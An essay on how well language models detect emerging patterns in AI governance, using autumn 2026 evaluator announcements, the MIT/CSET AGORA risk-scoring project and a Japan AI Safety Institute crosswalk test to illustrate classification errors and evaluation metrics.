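# How reliably language models detect emerging patterns in AI governance and industry behaviour

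## What monitoring AI governance with a language model involves

Monitoring AI governance means tracking what governments and companies do about artificial intelligence, including which laws and guidance they issue, what they promise, and whether they keep their promises. Much of this is record-keeping. The harder part is horizon scanning, the systematic search of many sources for early signs of change that may matter to policy. Knowledge4Policy's *ESPAS Horizon Scanning* describes a joint exercise by European Union institutions that aims to detect emerging "game changers" early and help set priorities among them. In horizon scanning, a weak signal is an early, sparse sign of a development that may or may not grow.

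Language models are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next word, and can therefore summarise, sort and answer questions about documents. Their main appeal for this work is the volume of text they can handle. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes policymakers as having too much information and too little attention, and notes that these models can search more text than a team could read. Many organisations have this problem. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 international exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from single government units to international initiatives, and covers AI-enabled analytics among the newer methods. Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, synthesised 64 published scans in its *Scan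 of scans*. These exercises look for technologies, such as quantum computing or bioengineering, and not for new rules. But the OECD paper reports that early signals are hard to interpret, and this is if anything harder in governance, where an announcement and a change in practice can look identical for months.

### Three events in autumn 2026

On October 15, 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator of advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access" at the company. On November 16 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company as embedded assessors. On December 3 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each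 hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which cited Reuters.

A language model asked what is emerging from these three announcements will readily produce a sentence like "AI companies are opening themselves to outside inspection". This is plausible, but the announcements do not contain enough information to show whether they reflect an emerging pattern or are just three separate events.

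The three events are not quite separate pieces of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on September 12 by pledging the same. At the end of that month the six companies signed a White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic's October announcement refers to both its September pledge and the accord. OpenAI presented its November programme as a way of honouring the accord, and the December statement put dates on the accord's promises. All three events therefore stem from commitments made within a few weeks in September. They are decent evidence that companies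 are acting on a particular set of pledges, but much weaker evidence that the industry is converging on outside inspection for reasons of its own, which is what the model's sentence suggests.

Another question is whether the events are the same kind of thing. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators at Anthropic have access comparable to an employee's and that the company cannot veto what they publish. At OpenAI the terms vary by assessor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months under "scoped rules of access", while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviours such as deception. Goodfire will report primarily to OpenAI's own researchers,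 an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the December auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work.

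If outside assessment was already common, the autumn added less than it seems. Companies had brought in outside researchers for some time, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A chart that begins in September shows a practice rising from nothing, while one that begins in February shows an existing practice becoming deeper at two companies and more public at all of them.

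The last step is to check whether companies follow through on their pledges. Some follow-through has already happened. METR used its new access to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR could freely share its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Other companies have made only a dated promise, so their follow-through can't be checked until after December 31. The most telling evidence would be a company outside the accord letting assessors in, because no September pledge would explain it.

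An analyst can work through these points for one pattern in a morning, but a monitoring tool has to get them right, or at least avoid serious errors, for every pattern it reports.

### From sources to report

Tools differ, but most of them pass documents through the same sequence of steps, and a different error can enter at each.

The first step is to choose the sources, which can introduce source selection bias, meaning that the documents do not represent the activity that the analyst takes them to show. Respondents in the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us* (2025) complained that English-language and Western sources dominate and can hide weak signals from elsewhere. The autumn example has this bias, since both companies that announced access are American, and so is the government that announced the deadline. Those documents cannot show whether Chinese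 developers were admitting outside assessors in the same months, however well the model processes them. The model may not fill the gap from its training either, because, as Fourie and colleagues put it, what is absent from the training data is largely absent from the output.

The tool then collects documents, usually through keyword searches, news feeds or automatic downloads, and it can miss relevant ones without any sign that it has done so. For example, The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports an executive order that rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" across US federal agencies. Any collector that searches agency websites for "artificial intelligence" may therefore lose documents from October 2026 onward, and the drop would look like declining government interest in AI, even though the government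 was signing accords on it at the time.

Long documents next need to be split into passages or summarized, and qualifications tend to get lost in the process. In the December statement the companies "committed to having in place" minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, but they only "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date. A summary that drops "aim" wrongly presents the meeting as a commitment. METR's November assessment opens with a notice about the redactions, so a reader given only the passage with the conclusions won't learn how much of the evidence is missing. Models also fabricate sources and figures, which Fourie and colleagues warn are hard to detect because the surrounding prose is fluent.

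The tool then sorts the documents by classification or clustering. Classification assigns them to categories fixed in advance, while clustering groups them by similarity without preset categories. The typical error in classification is putting a document in the wrong category, often because the category's boundary was vague. For example, two careful people could disagree about whether Goodfire's arrangement counts as independent assessment. A model may also classify the same document differently on different runs, because it picks each word by sampling from a set of probabilities. Clustering is prone to grouping documents by shared vocabulary instead of shared substance. The phrase "super intelligence" now appears in a safety accord, in the name of a White House task force and in an order about the terms agencies use, and a tool that weighs words heavily may put all three together.

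Each category or cluster needs a label, a short name distinct from its definition. "External audit" suggests settled standards and a signed opinion, "embedded evaluation" suggests researchers working on site, and "voluntary commitments" suggests that little has happened yet. All three labels fit the autumn documents, but a reader who sees only the label will form a different belief from each. This is a label framing effect, a change in findings caused by wording alone.

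Counting the sorted documents over time reveals trends, but it also introduces false ones. The December meeting alone led to at least four documents: a Semafor report, a White House statement on X, the Reuters story and, three days later, the article by Stan. A single programme can also appear under several dates. Transluce dated its announcement November 13, OpenAI dated its own November 16, and commentary was still appearing on November 28. The count means little unless someone decides what the unit is, because the same autumn contains three announcements, six companies or, at OpenAI alone, four agreements.

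Finally, the tool writes its report, which may include illusory patterns, or regularities that the data do not support. A language model's text sounds as confident when it is based on three documents as when it is based on three hundred. Fourie and colleagues recommend treating every output as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources, with a named person answerable for the result. This is sound advice, but the checking takes a lot of time. The World Economic Forum article describes foresight work turning into "an audit exercise" in which practitioners spend more time validating than imagining.

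Because the steps run in sequence, their losses compound. If choosing sources, collecting, splitting and classifying each lose one in ten of the relevant documents that reach them, about 66% survive (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and about a third are lost before any counting begins. The classifier, evaluated alone, would still find 90% of the relevant documents it receives. Published tests often examine only one step, because researchers can test a single step cleanly, and a good score on that step is an upper limit on how well the whole chain can perform.

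### Three tasks of rising difficulty

"Detecting patterns" covers tasks of very unequal difficulty, and a good result on one says little about the others.

Sorting documents into known categories is the easiest task. Someone writes a codebook of categories, definitions and coding rules, and the model applies it. A category called "third-party assessment of AI developers" would cover all three autumn announcements. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown gave language models this type of task with about a thousand AI governance documents. The task is tractable because experts can classify the same documents, and their coding serves as the answer key.

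Finding new groupings is harder because there is no correct answer to check them against. If nobody had written a category for outside assessors before September, a clustering tool might have put the three announcements together, which would have been a useful discovery. It might equally well have grouped Anthropic's announcement with METR's earlier reviews of the company, and the December statement with other White House business, since that statement also dealt with the security of cryptography. Neither arrangement is wrong, and which one is useful depends on what the reader wants to know, which the documents do not contain.

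Monitoring also involves detecting patterns early. A tool would have been most useful before September 12, when the public evidence that AI companies would promise to hire auditors was little more than METR's pilot and some reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. By December 4, the promises were in the newspapers. To detect the pattern early, a tool has to rank those few documents above thousands about other developments, most of which would come to nothing, with no confirmation available. This ability is also hard to test. Waiting to see whether predictions come true is slow, and tests on past events are prone to hindsight leakage, in which a model appears to foresee an event that its training data or sources already contained.

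Searching for weak signals is the hardest part of monitoring, but the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* lists generative AI among its recommended tools for the search, alongside patent analysis and crowd forecasting. Structured exercises follow, in which people work out how a risk might develop. The model suggests possible signals and people judge them, which is sensible because many of the suggestions are likely to be false.

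### How to measure whether a tool is right

Where an answer key does exist, a handful of standard measures apply. Take a tool that flags documents as relevant or not, and compare it with experts. Four outcomes are possible: a true positive (TP) is a relevant document that the tool flags, a false positive (FP) an irrelevant document that it flags, a false negative (FN) a relevant one that it misses, and a true negative (TN) an irrelevant one that it rightly leaves alone. Then:

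Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the tool flags. Raising one tends to lower the other. A tool that flags every document has perfect recall but very low precision, while one that flags only the most obvious document has high precision but very low recall. F1 combines the two into a single score that stays low unless both are reasonably high. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant documents that the tool flags. It is often confused with precision, which is a share of the flagged documents instead.

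Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what would be expected by chance. The coders can be two people, or a person and a model.

Kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of documents on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two coders each call 10 out of 100 documents relevant, and only 5 of those documents are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100, but two people handing out labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of documents, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

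When relevant documents are rare, most of what a tool flags can be irrelevant. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 documents in an archive concern a new development, and a tool has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, which would be respectable in most evaluations. The tool finds 18 of the 20 relevant documents but also flags about 200 of the 9,980 irrelevant ones. About 8% of the roughly 218 documents the analyst receives are relevant.

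The tool is not faulty. It would appear to perform very well on an archive where 2,000 of the 10,000 documents were relevant, as might be true of a broad category such as "regulation".

| Same tool, 90% recall, 2% false positive rate | Rare signal | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents among 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| True positives | 18 | 1,800 |
| False positives | about 200 | 160 |
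| Precision | 8% | 92% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa against experts | 0.15 | 0.89 |

A high score on common categories does not transfer to rare ones, and emerging developments are rare more or less by definition. Raw accuracy doesn't help either, because the tool classifies about 98% of documents correctly on the rare signal, while a tool that never flagged anything would classify about 99.8% correctly.

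Improving recall barely raises precision. Even with perfect recall, only 20 of the tool's roughly 220 flags would be real, a precision of 9%. For half the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall about elevenfold, from 2% to about 0.18%.

Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on how the flagged documents are used. It works well if a person reads them all. At five minutes each, the 218 flagged documents take about 18 hours, compared with more than 800 hours for the whole archive, and the reader finds 18 of the 20 relevant ones. If the flags go straight into a chart, however, it shows 218 documents about a development that only 20 discuss, and almost all of its ups and downs are noise.

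Recall is harder to check than precision. An analyst can measure precision by reading the 218 flagged documents. To measure recall, she has to find the 2 documents the tool missed among the 9,800 or so it left unflagged. A random sample of 500 of those would contain neither about nine times in ten. Even if the tool had missed half of the 20 relevant documents, the sample would contain none of them about six times in ten, and she could easily conclude that the tool was working well.

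## Classifying a thousand AI governance documents at MIT and Georgetown

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogues the risks of AI, had a language model score more than a thousand laws, bills, orders and standards for the risks and economic sectors they cover. The documents come from an archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The group publishes the results on a dashboard, and a September 2026 paper used them to describe gaps in US federal policy. At least one of those gaps may be due more to the archive than to policy.

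### What the archive contains

*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. Human screeners apply that test using written rules of thumb. A bill that mentions AI only in its opening findings does not qualify, because findings have no legal effect. A rule on driverless cars can qualify without using the words "artificial intelligence". AGORA generally excludes laws that predate modern machine learning, even when they plainly bear on AI. It therefore leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but would include guidance that applied the Act to a discriminatory AI system.

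The CSET team that runs AGORA leaves out securities regulation and tort law because the older law bearing on AI is potentially unbounded, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. Among newer documents, the team aims to collect every US federal law and regulation since 2020, enacted or proposed, and every enacted executive order. It collects other federal agency documents only if they are of major popular or scholarly interest, and state and foreign documents ad hoc.

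AGORA also splits some laws into separate documents. For example, it separates the scattered AI provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defence policy, so one defence act can count many times in a chart.

In AGORA's own thematic tagging, a human annotator reads each document and decides which of 77 codes apply, and a colleague reviews the result. To test the process, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic like Cohen's kappa that works better when a code rarely applies. Agreement was 0.83 overall but ranged from 0.43 to 1 across the codes. So even trained people with a long codebook disagree a good deal about a few codes, and the overall figure doesn't show which ones.

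Other teams build on AGORA too, including Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), who made a question-answering system from 947 of its documents.

### The scoring method and its pilot

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues), published on October 15, 2025, reported the MIT project's pilot results for more than 950 AGORA documents. A CSET notice of the same title, dated April 9, 2026, announced an update that covers more than 1,000.

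The project uses a separate MIT list of 24 AI risks, called subdomains, instead of AGORA's 77 codes. The risks include privacy, fraud, competition between developers and the welfare of AI systems. It also uses a list of 14 sectors based on the standard North American industry categories. The model gives each document a score from 1 to 3 on every risk and every sector. Under the rubric printed in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a document scores 1 on a risk it never mentions, and 2 if it spends at most a few sentences on the risk and describes no specific measures. It scores 3, or "good coverage", if it sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

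The April update replaced the pilot's five-point scale with the three-point one, which the team considered more reliable, and revised the prompts to make the model less overconfident, according to a summary by the video channel Learn By Doing With Steven, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

Each document needed 38 scores, one for each of 24 risks and 14 sectors, or about 38,000 for the archive. The team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents from several US jurisdictions. CSET reports that it then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to score the rest. Hung and colleagues add that the comparison covered cost as well as agreement between raters. Neither CSET's summary nor Hung and colleagues' footnote on the pilot gives an agreement figure, so neither shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 did beyond being the best of the five.

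Even a good figure would have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Six documents give 144 risk scores, but only six for each risk. A model that misjudges a particular risk on one document in four would still get all six right about 18% of the time (0.75 to the sixth power). If it were that bad at all 24 risks, it would get perfect scores on about four of them by chance. A test this small can rule out a very inaccurate model, but it is a poor way to find the one category that a good model misunderstands. Picking the best of five models on the same six documents also makes the winner look slightly better than it is.

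### The "governance failure" error

The MIT list includes a risk called governance failure, meaning that regulation and oversight are inadequate or fail to keep pace with AI. It comes first among the most covered risks in CSET's summary of the pilot. If this were true, lawmakers would be spending more words on the weakness of their own oversight than on security or privacy.

An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's dashboard, the *AI Governance Map*, marks governance failure with an asterisk and a warning that the model's understanding of the category is "not correct enough" to support ranking it among the most covered risks. According to the channel's summary of the April update, the model tends to label documents as covering governance failure when they use broad terms such as "risk management".

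A bill can create an AI office in a federal department and require yearly reports without addressing how oversight might go wrong. Such a bill is about governance but not governance failure. A model that matches on the word "governance", or on the general subject, will count it as governance failure anyway. AGORA's codebook makes this mistake less likely because it has separate groups of codes for risks and governance strategies, so the new office can be coded as a strategy. The MIT risk list has no separate codes for governance strategies.

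The rubric now includes a scoring note that a document describing general governance structures does not count as covering governance failure unless it explicitly describes how those structures might fail.

The September paper applies the project's scores to 684 federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. These are the seven most mentioned risks in it:

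| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 72 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |

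Governance failure ranks second by mentions, at 39% of the documents, and first by a wide margin on good coverage. Hung and colleagues print the note beside the rubric but don't repeat the dashboard's warning, and their abstract lists governance among the risks that get the most attention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current dashboard also lists governance failure second. It replaces the asterisk with a general caution that the model over-attributes coverage "when governance-related language is present".

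This does not show that the note failed. A category can keep its rank because the error persisted or because the ranking was roughly right all along. Telling these apart would require scoring the same documents with and without the note, and neither the paper nor the dashboard reports such a comparison. It is also unclear when the team added the note. If the April prompts already contained it, the model kept over-attributing despite it, but if the team added it later, its effect is unknown.

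Still, 267 looks high. Statutes rarely explain how their own oversight might fail, so under a strict reading of the note, few documents should do it at all, let alone 107 thoroughly. The rubric may be partly responsible, along with the model. Most risks are easy to tell apart from their remedies, as a data leak is from encryption. But the remedy for weak governance is more governance, so the boundary is vague and nearly any AI law could count as a measure against governance failure. A score of 3 depends on describing such measures.

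The rank is also fragile. Assuming the other counts are correct, governance failure would drop to third if only seven of its 267 documents were misclassified, and to seventh, just below fraud, if half were. The other counts may be wrong too. For example, "competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states cut corners on safety, but a model could easily apply the label to the many federal documents that say the United States must lead the world in AI.

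The paper's broader contrast is more reliable. Security and robustness each appear in more than 260 documents, against 38 for environmental harm, 36 for inequality and job quality, and 16 for the devaluation of human effort. Only a very large error would reverse that contrast, and the known bias adds documents to categories more than it removes them. Low counts are therefore better evidence of little attention than high counts are of much attention, but they aren't reliable evidence that a topic gets any attention at all. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, appear in nine documents, and a false positive rate of 1% would alone produce about seven.

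### Why finance looks neglected

Hung and colleagues compare these counts with a survey of 272 experts, who rated in late 2025 how vulnerable each sector was to each of the 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing the others' answers. Finance and insurance had a median rating of 5 on 17 of the 24 risks. Yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention the sector, and 36 of those give it good coverage. Public administration, which the experts rated as less vulnerable on most risks, appears in 392 documents.

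The authors turn this into a score. For each pair of a risk and a sector, they rescale the expert rating to run from 0 to 1 and subtract the share of the risk's documents that also mention the sector:

Divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − share of documents

Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, and 20% of the documents that cover fraud mention finance. The rating of 5 counts as 1, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A sector rated 3 and mentioned in half the documents would have a divergence of zero. Each sector's overall gap is the root mean square of its 24 divergences, which gives extra weight to large ones, and finance has the widest gap of any sector. Another version of the score also accounts for how many of the mentions reach good coverage, and finance and health care score highest on it.

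This is a reasonable way to rank sectors, but the scores mean little on their own. A sector rated 5 for a risk would have a gap of zero only if every document about that risk mentioned the sector, which will never happen. Hung and colleagues make this point and ask readers to treat the scores as a relative ranking. One risk, the welfare of AI systems, appears in no document, so it adds its full expert rating to every sector's gap. They repeated the analysis without that risk as a check.

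The more serious problem is what the archive covers. Banks, insurers and brokers work under a large body of general law on fraud, lending, disclosure and solvency. Much of it applies whether a person or a program makes the decision, but AGORA excludes it by design. Financial regulators' guidance specifically about AI is in scope, but AGORA collects such agency documents only if they have attracted wide interest. A sector with strong regulators and plenty of existing rules might therefore have few documents in AGORA because it needs fewer new laws that mention AI. Health care is in a similar position.

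The model may miss some finance documents too. According to the channel's summary, the sector scores depend heavily on explicit sector terms, so a bill about automated credit decisions might not register as finance if it never uses a word like "bank". The sector scores may therefore be too low, whereas the risk scores, such as the one for governance failure, tend to be too high when a document uses governance language, so low sector counts deserve as much suspicion as high risk counts.

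The definitions of two risks also appear to be swapped in the paper's appendix, which could affect the fraud comparison. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" has a definition about cyber weapons and mass harm, and "cyberattacks, weapon development or use" has one about cheating and blackmail. This may be only a mistake in the printed table. But if the model received the swapped definitions, the 160 fraud documents might largely be about weapons, which would explain why four in five of them leave out finance. Anyone with the project's prompt could quickly check which definitions the model received.

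Hung and colleagues acknowledge the problem of general law several times and say that their scores do not demonstrate a lack of regulation. They reasonably argue that the gap still deserves a closer look, because AI in finance may raise problems that older rules handle badly, such as decisions nobody can explain. But they also suggest that private firms may have to manage the risks themselves, or that state and local governments may have to step in. This follows only if existing federal law does not cover the risks, and the archive contains almost none of that law.

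The data support only the narrow claim that federal documents written specifically about AI seldom mention finance. To learn whether finance is under-governed, a specialist in financial regulation could list which existing rule, if any, covers each of the 17 risks. This would take perhaps a week and would not require a language model, though one might help with the search.

### Dead bills and American documents

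Hung and colleagues give equal weight to proposed and enacted texts, so a bill that never got out of committee counts as much as a major executive order. They list this among their limitations and accurately describe their results as a measure of "documentary attention". But the paper's title refers to "governance", and a reader who skips the methods may think the charts show the rules in force.

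The difference could be large. According to the channel's summary, 44% of the documents in the April update that the pipeline classed as binding law were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals. The dashboard lets users filter by legislative status, and filtering for enacted documents is a good habit. The unfiltered chart is useful for learning what legislators worry about, because dead bills are evidence of that, but it can mislead someone who wants to know which duties a hospital or a lender has.

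Document counts are also higher for sectors whose laws the archive splits into several documents. National security appears in 415 of the 684 federal documents, more than any other sector. Defence policy does dominate federal AI law, but AGORA also splits the yearly defence act into parts and counts each one separately. Counting whole acts would probably show a smaller lead.

The archive is also mostly American and mostly in English. Federal documents make up roughly two-thirds of it. AGORA's managers list Chinese central government documents and state laws among their priorities for expansion, in effect admitting that current coverage of both is thin. The September paper sensibly confines itself to federal documents, so its counts come from one legal system and one well-collected source. The dashboard shows the whole archive, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions there that the patterns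 are not representative of governance worldwide.

Some of its commentary goes further than its own cautions justify. The earlier dashboard presented the emphasis on model safety as a sign of where legislators were willing to put attention and resources. The current version gives a more modest explanation, that the pattern may reflect how mature a topic is or how well it fits existing legal concepts. But on the sector page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still draws a "policy implication" that AI governance documents in the archive have put institutions, technology and security ahead of consumer-facing and labour-intensive sectors. Consumer protection and employment law are old, general bodies of law, so the objection about finance applies here too.

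### Publishing before validation

On its project page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the patterns in the scores "indicative" and says that it has evaluated the method for reliability but is still working on a systematic validation study. It uses spot-checks to find misclassified documents and improve the tool. Hung and colleagues also list their reliance on model classifications as a limitation, and recommend that future work validate the classifications more extensively and account for their uncertainty in the final estimates.

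The project page's stated aims come close to a reason for publishing before validating the scores, though the page doesn't make that argument itself. The team wants to explore what a scalable method can and cannot do, and it asks users for feedback to make the tool more useful. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also offers a document view, where anyone can compare the model's scores for a single law with the text. For most researchers, a thousand scored documents with warnings attached are more useful than a validated set that arrives two years later, when a good share of the bills will have died.

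The weakness of this approach is that warnings can get lost when results are reported elsewhere. The specific note about governance failure was on one version of one dashboard, and by September the category had appeared in an abstract again. Spot-checks don't fix this, because they show that errors exist without showing how common they are. If users report ten bad scores, the true number could be fifty or five thousand.

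Much of the same team did the validation in another study. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied the same 24 risks to 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest companies to see which AI risks the companies publicly acknowledge. They searched the documents for keywords and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify the 7,085 passages they found. The model had to support each risk it identified with a quotation from the passage.

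Human coders then independently classified 500 randomly drawn passages. Cohen's kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, depending on the coder, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two humans. The researchers measured agreement on which risks were present using Jaccard similarity, the number of risks that both coders chose divided by the number that at least one chose. It averaged 0.51 to 0.76 between model and human, and 0.48 to 0.64 between humans. A person also reviewed the evidence behind the result for each company and risk, making 4,800 decisions in total.

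These results are much stronger grounds for trust than six documents, but they have gaps. The agreement figures are averages over all the risks, which can hide one bad category, as may have happened in the governance pilot. The final review caught false positives better than omissions, because reviewers who start from the passages the model flagged won't see the ones it missed. The task was also easier in one respect, since a passage of at most a few paragraphs leaves less room for confusion than an entire statute.

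Reviewing all 38,000 governance scores by hand would defeat the purpose of using a model, but checking one doubtful category would take little work. Two people who know AI policy could independently read a random 50 of the 267 federal documents that the model marked for governance failure and decide whether each describes how governance might fail. That would estimate the category's precision to within about 13 percentage points. Reading another random 50 of the 417 unmarked documents would give a rough idea of what the model misses. If the two readers disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the model, the problem is the category's definition, and a better model won't fix it.

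## Two tests against experts: the Japan AI Safety Institute and the OECD policy survey

The MIT project published its scores before comparing many of them with human judgments, but two other groups have published such comparisons. In April 2026 researchers at the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body that develops ways of evaluating AI, reported how five models differed from three specialists in comparing policy documents. VTT, Finland's state-owned research centre, compared GPT-4o's answers to an OECD policy survey with those of government officials. The two tests used such different measures that little can be concluded from the contrast between the Japanese result, which looks poor, and the Finnish one, which looks excellent.

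### Comparing documents activity by activity

A crosswalk sets two documents side by side under the same headings to show where they agree. The Japan AI Safety Institute plans to standardise the procedure for guides, evaluation datasets and other AI safety material, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, used language models to produce crosswalks. The crosswalks' headings are the 15 activities in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Activity Map on AI Safety* (2025), which include red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), incident reporting, data quality and international cooperation. The institute drew these activities from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the 2024 Seoul summit.

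The team chose ten public documents. One, the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, served as the fixed point, and the team compared each of the other nine with it:

- the ASEAN guide on AI governance and ethics
- a yearly review of Canada's AI safety research programme
- the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI
- the Trump administration's 2025 action plan
- the Singapore Consensus on safety research priorities
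- an OECD report on AI in government
- South Korea's framework act on AI, in a draft translation
- the Japanese institute's own 2024 status report
- France's 2025 National Strategic Review

ChatGPT-5.2 first read each document and extracted its activities, defined as a specific actor doing a specific thing. It gave a quotation and page number for each activity and assigned it to exactly one of the 15 headings. The researchers froze these lists and gave them to the five models under test in place of the documents. Under each heading, a model summarised both sides, described the difference in a sentence or two, and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). With nine pairs and 15 headings, each model gave 135 scores.

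Freezing the lists made sense for a test of scoring, because if each model had extracted its own activities, differences in their scores could have come from either the extraction or the scoring. But as Semitsu and colleagues acknowledge, the test does not cover extraction, the step where an invented activity or a wrong heading would arise.

Their two printed examples from the UK agenda suggest that such errors matter, since every later score depends on how passages are classified. ChatGPT-5.2 put the hiring of technical experts under "Human Capital Investment and Education", which the activity map defines as improving digital literacy and education. It also put a passage headed "International protocols", about bringing developers and international actors together around standards, under policy frameworks instead of international cooperation. Neither choice is absurd, and the institute warned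 in the activity map that terms in the field are vague and overlap.

One set of scores may show the consequences. When the three human experts compared the UK agenda with both American documents, they all gave the Biden order 0 on "Ensuring Inclusive Access" and the Trump plan 3 or 4. The Biden order has a section on equity and civil rights, so the extraction step probably put little or nothing from it under that heading. The scoring rule gives 0 when either document has no activity under a heading, so a 0 can mean that two documents conflict or that one list is empty. An analyst could therefore draw the doubtful conclusion that American policy moved towards the British position on inclusion between 2023 and 2025.

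### Five models, five sets of scores

The five models were Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next 80B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3 30B, all open-weight models that anyone can download. The team used the same prompt and settings for each, so differences in the scores came from the models. Part of those differences may still be ordinary variation between runs, because the analysis uses only one score per model for each comparison.

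Semitsu and colleagues concluded from the differences in the models' scores that the choice of model substantially affects the crosswalk. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 disagreed considerably, and Nemotron's scores tended to differ from those of the other models. Scores for the Canadian review also varied widely under several headings, including information sharing, security and data protection. If a government used Gemma for one year's crosswalk and Qwen for the next, documents could therefore appear to converge or diverge even if their text had not changed.

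Disagreement was also large on content authentication, which covers watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated material. The average score was low for every document pair. Semitsu and colleagues suggest that the concept is ambiguous or contested in the models' training data. A simpler explanation is that the prompt includes a sample of the required output, in which content authentication has a score of 0. A weaker model may have copied the 0 while a stronger one treated it as a formatting example, which would produce both the low average and the disagreement. Nobody has tested this, but changing the sample score and rerunning the models would take an afternoon.

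Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote. This helps when models make different mistakes, since the mistakes partly cancel out, but it does not correct errors they share, such as a bad extraction or a misleading sample. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. When annotating descriptions of rituals, models agreed with one another much less than human coders did, and models with similar overall accuracy often disagreed on particular cases, which limits what a simple vote can add.

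Disagreement between models may be more useful as a warning. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where models disagreed with one another. An analyst could sensibly save time by running three cheap models and reading only the passages where they differ, though this won't catch passages that all three get wrong in the same way.

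### The gap from the experts

Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs, which compared the UK agenda with the Biden order and with the Trump plan. That gave 30 comparisons and 90 human scores. The models' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 1 to 2 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

Semitsu and colleagues print all 90 human scores, so we can calculate a baseline for judging a difference of 1 to 2 points. A program that ignored the documents and scored every comparison 2 would have differed from the experts by 1.1 points on average, and one that scored every comparison 3 would have differed by 1.2. The best models were therefore about as close to the experts as these programs, and the worst were further away.

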